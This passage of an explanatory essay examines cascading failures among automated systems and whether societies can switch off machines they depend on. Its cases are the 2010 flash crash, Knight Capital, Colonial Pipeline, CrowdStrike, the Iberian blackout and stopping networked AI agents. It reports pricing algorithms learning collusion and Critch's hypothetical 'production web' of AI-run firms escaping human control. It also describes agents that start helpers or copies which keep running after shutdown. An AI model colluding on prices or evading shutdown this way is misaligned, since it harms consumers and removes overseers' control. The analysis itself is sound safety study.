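The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of machines. Among *n* machines there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 19,900 for 200 machines and 1,999,000 for 2,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but somebody has to work out which ones can. Collins also recounts that the first ships with radar could move quickly through fog because everything else on the screen was slow or still. Once many ships had radar and sped up, they began to collide, even though every radar set was working.

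Perrow places assembly lines and most manufacturing among systems with simple interactions and loose coupling, where the usual accident is a preventable failure of one component. Many of the world's industrial robots probably fail one at a time, as long as they don't share updates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI must show the interactions that matter. According to a rival school, high reliability theory, training and learning from experience can keep even risky systems safe. Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in American nuclear defence and found high reliability theory inadequate.

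Perrow suggests that global financial markets, a newer system, may meet both conditions. They are a useful test because programs do much of the trading and leave detailed records.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary.

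Traders were already nervous about Greek debt. The trouble centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Standing offers to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program. The sale took 20 minutes. When the same group had once made a sale of similar size, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

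| Participant | Instruction or usual practice | Effect that afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's sell program | Sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price | Sold faster as others traded more |
| High-frequency traders | Trade constantly, but hold no more than three or four thousand contracts | Bought from the fund, then sold on |
| Arbitrage traders | Buy the index where it is cheap and sell it where it is dear | Carried the fall from futures into shares |
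| Share dealers' safety systems | Pause when prices move past a set limit | Removed buyers from the share market |
| Placeholder quotes | Keep a price posted at all times, however absurd | Filled orders at a penny or at $100,000 |
| The futures exchange's stop logic | Pause trading to prevent a cascade of falling prices | Halted the E-Mini for five seconds |

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce what they held, and the price fell by about 3 per cent. With few other buyers left, they passed contracts among themselves, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds but ending up with only about 200 more. The sell program was set to sell another nine contracts for every extra 100 traded in the previous minute, even if no lasting buyer had appeared. The price fell another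 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's stop logic halted trading in the E-Mini. Trading resumed five seconds later, and prices steadied and soon began to recover. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause gave participants time to enter, change or cancel orders. The program that had set off the selling kept running until about 2:51 while prices rose, so the market recovered without anyone having to find and disconnect it.

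Pauses worked less well in the share market. Dealers' systems stopped automatically so that staff could check what was happening. Some staff suspected bad data, and others feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of dealers withdrew completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of the securities. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel them.

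Stopping all trading in the E-Mini for five seconds therefore did almost no harm, while separate stops by many firms took away the buyers everyone else relied on, even though each dealer's switch worked as intended. The disconnection argument is based on the harm from turning off one machine while the others keep running, so it is a poor guide when many owners turn theirs off at once.

Most securities were back to sensible prices by about 3 p.m., and over 98 per cent of shares traded within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. The regulators took much longer to explain what had happened. They issued a preliminary report after 12 days and their full findings on 1 October, nearly five months after the crash (SEC, 2010).

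People still disagreed about whom to blame. In a survey that June, over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded that day as they had on the previous three. If so, a malfunction in their programs would not explain what happened. Their usual way of trading, harmless the day before, helped speed up the crash because of what other traders were doing.

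### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, an order-routing program at Knight Capital, an American broker, malfunctioned and turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An older function, called Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its computers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

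When trading opened, seven servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, the same setting started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to make it stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but nothing passed that information to the router. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

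People had several chances to notice the problem. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly while the router kept running, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

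Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran. Disconnecting it immediately would probably have cost far less, since the router usually handled around 1 per cent of American share trading and customers could have gone to other brokers. But Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they tried to diagnose it while it was live. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

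An automatic limit could have contained the fault. Knight had assigned the account a $2 million limit but had not linked it to the system that sent orders. Bought and sold positions together came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second at an even pace, so a working limit might have stopped the router within a second or so.

This makes Knight weaker evidence for Perrow's argument than the flash crash. The SEC found that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the incident, and that kind of remedy works for component failures. But Knight does show that an easy-to-use off switch helps little when the damage takes seconds and diagnosis takes 45 minutes, whereas Wiener's bottle-maker had six months to notice his mistake.

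### Prices that rise with nobody agreeing to raise them

Both trading disasters were at least visible within minutes. Pricing programs can raise prices together without any sudden event to alert people.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two firms selling similar products. A program that learned by trial and error set each firm's prices. In every period, the program chose one of 15 prices, received its firm's profit and both firms' prices, and updated its estimate of which choice would earn the most in the long run. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices.

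The researchers measured the result as Δ = (π − π_c)/(π_m − π_c), where π is the average profit the programs earned, π_c the profit under competition and π_m the profit if the two firms acted as one monopoly, so Δ runs from 0 under competition to 1 under monopoly. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices back up over several periods. This pattern makes undercutting unprofitable, as a human cartel would want. With four firms, Δ fell to about 0.56, so adding competitors brought profits closer to the competitive level but not all the way down to it.

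The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, longer than most real shops could wait. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, also showed that the result depends on how the program learns. Prices stayed well above the competitive level when a program learned only from the price it had charged, but fell close to that level when it also worked out what other prices would have earned. Slow learning may not protect customers for long, though. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models reached high prices quickly in simulated markets.

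German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a central database, provide evidence from real businesses. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. Stations that appeared to adopt the software raised their margins by about 9 per cent on average, but those with no local competitor showed no increase. Where two stations competed, margins rose by about 28 per cent if both adopted the software, beginning roughly a year after adoption, but did not rise if only one did.

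The comparison with isolated stations is persuasive, because software that merely forecast demand better should have helped them too. The study is weaker where it relies on a guess, based on changes in pricing habits, about which stations adopted the software. A station whose habits changed may also have changed its manager or strategy that month, and the correction for this is only indirect, using adoption decisions across each station's brand.

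If the finding is right, drivers paid more for about a year or longer before anyone could have identified the cause. Any station owner could have switched the software off in an afternoon, but none had a reason to, because each program was doing what its owner wanted. This case therefore contradicts both the assumption that machines fail separately and the assumption that the people who can switch them off will do so when they should.

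### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described this kind of failure across a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Firms that use it make deals faster, so competitors adopt it, and it soon does most of the managing. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. A glassworks in such a web might make panels for a solar plant, which powers a quarry, which supplies the glassworks with sand. None of the orders these firms filled would come from a person.

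Meanwhile people enjoy cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the firms do any harm. Regulators lose track of the transactions. By the time people agree that the web of firms is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on it too heavily to stop it.

Critch tells the story three times, changing which jobs firms automate first and whether banks keep up, but the ending is always the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, closing one automated firm would achieve little if another took over its orders, because competition would still reward whoever produced most.

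Some organisations already pursue goals that none of their parts control. *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, describes "social machines" made of people and technical devices, from assembly lines to the recommendation systems of video websites. A recommendation system learns from millions of users' choices and shapes what they see next, but no user directs it. Such examples make the middle of Critch's story easier to believe, although these systems still need human participation and his web does not.

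The closed loop is the conjectural part of the story. No group of firms today mines, builds, powers and repairs everything it needs without human work. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story and labels its self-contained web hypothetical. A looser web that still needed human customers or technicians could do a great deal of harm, but people could refuse to buy from it or work for it.

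A second doubt concerns the claim that no part is at fault. If every firm's software served its shareholders well, the shareholders could tell it to spend some of the profits on protecting farmland and water. But in Critch's story, the software's real objectives are opaque settings that training tuned for productive business, so each machine's goals already differ somewhat from its owners'. The story could work without that defect if boards stopped consulting their software because every meeting slowed the firm down. But then boards and governments would also have to fail for years to agree on a slower pace, which is a claim about politics more than machines.

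### What groups of AI agents have done so far

Experiments with AI agents have shown clumsier failures than those Critch describes. Mert Cemri and colleagues studied systems in which several agents built on language models divide up a task. Their study used 1,600 annotated records of such systems, from seven software frameworks, and identified 14 types of failure, according to Meiklejohn (2026) in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* reports that the failures fall into three groups: poor specification of the task, poor coordination and poor checking of the result. In a bottle factory, for example, one agent might order sand in tonnes, another might read the figure as kilograms, and a third might check only that an order exists.

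These failures mostly spoil the task at hand, and Cemri and colleagues could reduce them by redesigning the systems. They are evidence that a group can fail in ways its members don't alone, but they are hardly evidence that groups escape control.

Agents that are too similar pose a different problem. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that one odd input can make them all fail together, and that to a supervisor this looks like agreement. If three independent checkers each miss one error in ten, all three will miss the same error only one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same checker may all miss the same one in ten, and the supervisor will see three approvals for each missed error.

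It can also be hard to tell who should step in, though Knight's staff at least knew that the faulty system was theirs. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes agents that start other agents, so that no one is ever clearly responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent's owner may die while the agent keeps running.

### What circuit breakers need

The best reply to these worries is that financial regulators have learned to contain such failures. Within five weeks of the flash crash, the SEC approved automatic pauses (circuit breakers) for the shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes across the United States. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that brokers must block orders above pre-set financial limits. Knight broke this rule and paid $12 million in the first case brought under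 it (SEC, 2013).

The five-second pause is encouraging evidence, but buyers might have returned without it, and the exchange had an interest in saying its system worked. Thresholds also matter, since the United States already had circuit breakers for the whole share market on 6 May and none of them tripped.

Several features of finance made these remedies practical. Trades pass through a small number of exchanges, which can halt all trading at once. A price is a single number that a simple program can monitor. A trade delayed by five minutes is usually still worth making, and exchanges can cancel a bad one afterwards. Regulators also have the authority to impose common rules and fine firms that ignore them.

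Other sectors have some of these features. German petrol stations report to one database, and freezing their prices for an hour would do little harm, but an alarm set for sudden jumps will miss a margin that creeps up over a year. Hospitals have trained staff and clear authority, but they often cannot wait. A surgeon cannot stop mid-operation while someone traces a software fault. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* notes that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. A clinic, for example, can postpone a check-up.

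Manufacturers can create slack by holding stock. A bottle factory with two weeks of stock can stop every machine for that long and still supply its customers. But the warehouse costs money every day, even when nothing goes wrong. Perrow gives a similar example from nuclear power, where Canadian reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends automated monitors that halt an AI agent or call a person when something looks wrong. That would help with a single faulty agent, as a working limit would have helped Knight. With thousands of agents, separate monitors could act like the share dealers' safety systems on 6 May. If every company's purchasing agent halted in response to the same strange price, suppliers would lose their customers within minutes. A common pause would avoid that, but the agents deal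 with one another through many unrelated websites and services, so no exchange could stop them all for five seconds.

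## Can a society switch off machines it depends on?

Even if someone could pause every company's purchasing agent at once, a long pause might leave shops without food. The disconnection argument holds only if people can turn off any machine with little harm. That can stop being true even if the machine, its switch and its owner stay the same, because the harm depends on how well people can manage without the machine.

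### From steam engines to "suicide"

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller translates a foreign treatise called "The Book of the Machines". Its fictional author argues by analogy that machines may one day become conscious. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to check that change "while we can still check it". He would even destroy the most advanced machines in use, though he admits that they are harmless.

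Butler's character makes an argument about dependence that does not need conscious machines. He points out that people relied on steam power to increase their numbers, so suddenly giving it up would not return them to their earlier life. It would be as though the population had doubled overnight with no extra means of feeding anyone. If a country once fed ten million people with horses and now feeds twenty million with steam, it cannot simply go back to horses, which never fed more than ten million.

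More than a century later, Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, found a modern version of the argument in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the passage at length. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs killed three people over 17 years and wounded many others, including a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

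Kaczynski assumed that computer scientists would build machines that do everything better than people. He expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. He thought the decisions that kept society running would eventually become too complex for people to make intelligently, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

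The argument has five premises:

1. At each step, giving a task or decision to machines works better than keeping it with people.
2. People therefore hand over more and more, without ever deciding to hand over everything.
3. As they do so, they lose the means of managing without the machines.
4. Stopping the machines comes to cost more than any harm that people could prevent by stopping them.
5. People have no other way to change what the machines do.

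If all five hold, people can keep formal control but lose effective control without anyone making a foolish choice. When Joy raised a related worry about people merging with robots, his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Anyone who gave Kaczynski the same answer would concede much of his argument, because he expected dependence to grow through gradual changes that people accepted.

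Butler's version shows that people can lose the ability to manage without machines even when the machines are as simple as steam engines, which make no decisions. But depending on something does not by itself put it in control. Nobody would turn off a city's water for a month, yet the water company still controls the supply because it can change the pressure, replace a pump or dig another well. Kaczynski rules out such adjustments by assuming that people no longer understand the decisions involved. That assumption about human judgement could be false even if switching the machines off would be ruinous.

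### How sure must people be before they stop a machine?

Suppose an engineer suspects that a system is doing harm. Let *p* be the chance that she is right, *H* the harm that stopping the system now would prevent if she is, and *C* the loss from stopping it, including the loss from doing without it until it runs again. Stopping the system causes the loss *C* whether or not she is right. Leaving it running causes an expected harm of *pH*. Stopping is therefore better when *pH* > *C*, which means that the chance she is right must exceed *C*/*H*.

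The table works this out for systems that could each do $100 million of harm.

| System | Cost of stopping it | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|
| A workshop machine | $0.1 million | 0.1 per cent |
| A payment network, while shops still take cash | $10 million | 10 per cent |
| The same network, after most shops have got rid of their cash tills | $60 million | 60 per cent |
| The same network, after people have stopped carrying cash | $120 million | Even certainty is not enough |

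The network's software is identical in the last three rows. An engineer who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the network is misdirecting payments should stop it while shops still take cash, but leave it running once most shops no longer do. In the last row she should leave it running even if she can prove the fault, unless she can find a less damaging remedy than a full stop. Kaczynski's claim that switching off would amount to suicide is an extreme case of that row, in which *C* is nearly everything people have.

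The bar for switching off the network, *C*/*H*, rises when the alternatives to it disappear, because a stoppage then does more damage while a fault does about as much as before. Heavier use does not always raise the bar. If the network handles ten times as many payments, stopping it may do ten times as much damage, but a fault may also misdirect ten times as much money, in which case *C*/*H* does not change.

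The rule also connects two premises of the disconnection argument that look independent, namely that switching a machine off does little harm and that people will understand it in time. The owner of the workshop machine hardly needs to understand it, because stopping it is worthwhile even if only one stop in 1,000 is necessary. The engineer at the cashless network has to be more than 60 per cent sure that she should stop it, and she has to reach that confidence before the harm is done. As people depend more on their machines, they need to understand them better to keep the same control over them.

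Whoever holds the switch may consider only some of the losses. A network's owner loses fees during a stoppage, while shops lose sales and customers go without meals. The owner will stop the network too readily if it ignores those other losses, and too late if it ignores the harm that a fault does to shops and customers.

### The pipeline that its own operator stopped

Colonial Pipeline runs about 5,500 miles of pipe and carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. On 7 May 2021 its staff found that criminals had encrypted its office computers and were demanding a ransom. A control-room supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down that morning. The company wanted to stop the malicious software from spreading to the separate network that controls the pipeline, "if it had not already", according to testimony quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline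 CEO about cyberattack shutdown*.

The chief executive, Joseph Blount, defended the decision a month later at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). He said that even a "one percent chance" that the attackers had reached the control network made it worth shutting the pipeline down. This stopping rule sets *p* at 0.01, which is correct if attackers in the control network could do at least a hundred times as much harm as the shutdown. By then, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had got that far. The decision may still have been right, because a suspicion with a 1 per cent chance of being true should turn out to be false 99 times in 100.

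The pipeline was down from Friday until the following Wednesday afternoon. It normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, so the shutdown delayed roughly half a billion gallons. Nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel. GBH (2021) reported that panic buying led to temporary shortages in 11 states and Washington, D.C., and Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol and fighting in queues. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, worth $4.4 million, and the Department of Justice later recovered 63.7 of them.

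Drivers and businesses therefore bore much of the cost. One senator asked Blount whether any of Colonial's cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the American economy. "I would not say that we approached it that way," he answered, adding that the company's first goal had always been to run the pipeline safely and securely. If the full cost of a shutdown was five times Colonial's share, a 1 per cent threshold based on that share alone should have been 5 per cent. The company may have been too willing to shut down, the opposite of what Kaczynski feared.

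Colonial was much less able to run its pipeline by hand than to shut it down. It ran small sections manually to ease the shortage, but its operations team judged that repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole system that way. Blount also said that many of the people who had once operated such pipelines manually "are retiring or they are gone", and that Colonial was fortunate still to have a few. *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021) puts the company's staff at about 950, including office workers, or one person for every six miles of pipe.

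Colonial made the restart easier by keeping the idle pipe under pressure. Staff read gauges in the field and drove more than 29,000 miles along the route to look for physical damage, so the pipeline needed a great deal of human work even while it was shut down. Some office computers stayed off much longer, and Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems in the week of the hearing.

Blount's explanation of how Colonial became so important fits the first two premises of the dependence argument well. Customers chose it because it was reliable and was the cheapest way to move their fuel. Apart from a couple of hours around the turn of the millennium, the whole system had never been down at once. Customers who have never gone without a service have little reason to pay for a substitute, so a good safety record can make an eventual stoppage more expensive.

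### Eight and a half million crashed computers

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software. The update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of those running Microsoft Windows, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024).

That small fraction included computers at about a quarter of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies, and at every airline on the list. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the outage cost the listed companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. SecurityWeek reports from the same analysis that airlines lost an average of $143 million each. Parametrix, which works in insurance against such outages, estimated only direct losses to large American firms, so its figure largely leaves out the harm from stranded passengers and postponed medical appointments.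 The share of machines that stopped was a poor guide to how much people depended on them, because an airline can do without most of its computers for a morning, but not without the ones that check in passengers.

CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and a corrected one at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to a retrospective on uinat.pages.dev (2025). Restarting the computers took far longer. CrowdStrike issued an automatic fix, but technicians still had to sit down at machines, apply an update and decide which ones to repair first, as IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams* (2025) describes. If each repair takes 15 minutes, ten technicians need 100 working hours each to repair 4,000 machines. Most of the affected machines were running again by 25 July, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*, though the work continued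 after that. Parametrix found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than users of cloud systems.

A technician may need a recovery key to repair a computer with an encrypted disk. GlyphSignal's *2024 CrowdStrike related IT outages* reports that several organisations kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. These organisations were locked out because their fallback depended on the system it was supposed to replace.

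### Restarting a dead grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. As with Colonial, protective shutdowns played a part, but these were automatic, and no person ordered a general stop.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) identifies a combination of factors rather than a single cause. The voltage in Spain rose too high and generators disconnected, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. Three large groups of disconnections occurred within 20 seconds, and within four seconds of the last, Spain's alternating-current links to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

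An automatic defence began cutting off customers, which helps when a grid has too little power, but it could not fix excess voltage. Operators could lower the voltage by connecting devices called shunt reactors, which in Spain they switched by hand. At 12:32 they had about 58 per cent of that capacity connected, and they had no time to connect the rest. Manual control was useful in the slower work of restoring the grid, but it was too slow to stop a collapse that took less than half a minute.

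Restarting a grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers rely on "black-start" plants, which can start without outside power. Each supplies a small island of the network, and engineers later join the islands together. Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, though some first attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. ENTSO-E (2025) reports that two plants in Portugal started at 16:11 and 17:26 after earlier attempts had failed. Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22. Spain finished at about 04:00, more than 15 hours after a collapse that took 24 seconds. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 07:00.

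Spain and Portugal had some outside help. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, Europe's grid had separated from the Iberian one automatically and safely, so the rest of the continent kept its power. Operators re-energised the eastern part of the link between France and Spain about an hour after the collapse.

During the 2025 Iberian blackout, shop assistants recorded cash sales with pen and paper, and the Spanish government deployed 30,000 police, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. At least seven people died from indirect consequences, heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports. Three of them were members of one family who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, which the article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* attributes to their backup power source, a home generator believed to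 have been faulty.

### Keeping a way to manage without the machine

The three cases show that stoppages are expensive and suggest ways to make them cheaper. For example, losing cash tills raises *C* even if the payment network doesn't change, so keeping the tills would hold *C* down.

An operator may be able to act on weaker suspicion by stopping only part of a system. In the cashless network, a full stop costs $60 million and prevents $100 million of harm, so it is justified only if the harm is at least 60 per cent likely. Suppose that blocking only transfers above $10,000 costs $3 million and prevents 80 per cent of the harm. The probability needed then falls to 3 ÷ 80, or just under 4 per cent. In general, a partial stop lowers the probability needed when the share of the harm it prevents is larger than its share of the full stop's cost.

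But to shut down only part of a system, an operator has to know which part to stop. Blount testified that a company needs days to inspect computers that attackers have encrypted, so on the first morning Colonial could not tell whether the attack had spread beyond its office network. Clear separation between the office and control networks might have let Colonial keep pumping, and it later brought in specialists to strengthen that separation. Europe's automatic split from the Iberian grid is better evidence for partial disconnection, because engineers had built the boundary in advance and it worked when needed.

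Redundancy means having a second system that can take over, and it helps only if that system does not share the first one's weakness. A hospital's spare computers were no use as backups on 19 July if they all ran the same CrowdStrike software. Parametrix similarly advised insurers to spread their business across industries that rely on different service providers.

The second system must also be big enough to replace the first. While Colonial's pipeline was down, regulators let truck drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads. If a tanker truck holds 9,000 gallons, replacing the pipeline would take about 11,000 loads a day. At the hearing, Senator James Lankford called for duplicate pipelines in some places, but a spare pipeline earns little while the cheaper one is working.

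Stockpiles can cover a shutdown for a time without a second system. The petrol in filling stations' tanks could have softened the loss of the pipeline for a few days, but panic buyers moved much of it into their own tanks and containers, despite governors' appeals not to hoard. Stockpiles therefore need some form of rationing. Many services also cannot be stockpiled; a bank, for example, cannot approve card payments before customers make them.

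Backup arrangements decay unless people practise using them, and the evidence on how well they are maintained is mixed. Iberia had black-start plants, and enough of them eventually worked, but the failed attempts suggest that operators had not tested them well enough. The ENTSO-E panel made recommendations on black-start capability and testing, and Digital Substation's account of the final report calls for mandatory tests every three years or after significant changes to certain control and protection systems. Colonial held tabletop exercises for cyberattacks, but its response plan did not cover ransoms. Blount credited decades of emergency training for the speed of the restart. He had an interest in saying so, but the supervisor did stop the pipeline on the first morning without waiting for proof.

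Practising a shutdown can cost much less than it saves. Suppose one cash-only day a year costs a country $0.5 million and keeps enough tills and banknotes in use that stopping the payment network costs $10 million instead of $60 million. The drill pays for itself if the network has to stop more than once in a hundred years. It also lets engineers stop the network when they think there is a 10 per cent chance that something is wrong, rather than 60 per cent. But the network's owner gains little from the drill, because shops and customers get most of the saving. The owner may also prefer that nobody can do without its network.

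### "Easily disconnected" for a whole economy

A single machine is easy to disconnect if someone can reach the switch and people can easily do without the machine. Whether a society can safely switch off a system that its whole economy uses depends on how long people can manage without it. Let *D* be the time needed to find the fault, *S* the time needed to repair and restart the system, and *R* the time for which reserves and substitutes can keep essential services going. People can stop the system without grave harm if *R* is at least *D* + *S*.

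In the CrowdStrike outage, the fault lasted little more than an hour (*D*), but the repair took days (*S*). A firm that could take orders on paper for an afternoon could have kept working through the fault, but not until the repair was finished. In Spain, a hospital with 24 hours of generator fuel would have outlasted the blackout, but a telephone mast with a four-hour battery would not.

Turning off a system amounts to suicide when *R* is very short and *D* + *S* is very long, as it would be if a country stopped all its food deliveries and needed a year to restart them. None of the three stoppages was close to that extreme. But they all ended within days or weeks, and each recovery relied on systems that still worked. Colonial could call on trucks and outside experts, technicians used working computers to repair crashed ones, and Spain and Portugal could draw power from France. These recoveries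 are good evidence that a rich society can survive the loss of one important system for a short time, but they provide little evidence that it could stop many at once.

So the test has to cover systems together as well as one by one. Cash can replace a payment network, but the vans that deliver it need fuel, the pumps that supply the fuel need electricity, and the grid may need working computers to restart. A country could have an adequate fallback for each of these and still be unable to switch them all off on the same day. Before calling its machines easy to disconnect, it would need to know which ones it can stop together, for how long, and in what order people can restart them.

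## What does it take to stop a networked AI system?

Colonial's control-room supervisor could order the whole pipeline shut down because one company ran all of it. An AI agent may run on one company's computer, rely on a model on another company's servers and place orders with a third. Stopping the agent and its effects can require all three companies to act, and each sees only its own part.

### The red button

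Under the international standard ISO 13850, the emergency stop on a factory machine must override every other command, and resetting the button must not by itself restart the machine. Designers can have the stop cut the power immediately or brake the machine before cutting the power, which is safer for a heavy saw blade that would otherwise keep spinning.

A machine's stop button works well because the danger is a moving object in one place, such as a blade that can't cut anyone once it stops. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Nitzberg says that one big switch can shut off every machine in a factory, but that an equivalent for AI is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

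Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, sounds more confident in the same article. He says that if a company controls the servers that run a model, cutting their power or network connection may be enough to stop it. He calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" but a worldwide one almost impossible. The two men are mostly describing different tasks, and the difficulty depends on how far the system's work has spread.

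### What people have to cut

Suppose the bottle factory buys its sand through an AI agent. The agent's program runs on the factory's computer and sends requests to a language model on a developer's servers. It acts through accounts at a bank and several suppliers. One morning it starts ordering from a fraudulent supplier, and the manager wants to stop it.

| What to cut | Who can usually cut it | What may carry on |
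|---|---|---|
| The running program | The factory | Other programs it started, and tasks it scheduled for later |
| Access to the model | The model's developer, or the factory by closing its account | Programs that use a different model |
| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | The factory, and the bank or supplier that issued them | Requests that the bank or supplier has already accepted |
| Network access | The factory, or the company that hosts its computers | Anything already running elsewhere |
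| Copies elsewhere | Whoever runs each copy | Copies that nobody knows about |
| Instructions already sent | The bank or supplier that received them | Completed payments and deliveries |

If an agent places two orders a minute and a manager notices after half an hour, ending the program prevents further orders but does not cancel the 60 already sent. An opinion article in Gulf News makes this point with a hypothetical payment. After stopping the agent, the business still has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can be halted. Similarly, stopping an agent from changing customer records does not correct the records it has already changed.

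If nothing is running elsewhere, the manager may only need to cut the network connection, because that also stops the agent from reaching the model, the bank and the suppliers. But if the agent has started helpers on rented servers, she needs other people to act. Suppose a complete stop depends on six organisations, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of acting within the hour. The chance that all six do so is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent.

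On 20 August 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, published a blog post with advice on such agents. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The post followed an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*.

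CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" rapidly on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. Ending the agent's own processes may not be enough, the NCSC warns, according to Gulf News. An organisation may also need to restrict network access and break the links between its agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. The bottle factory may therefore need to take the steps in the first, second and fourth rows of the table.

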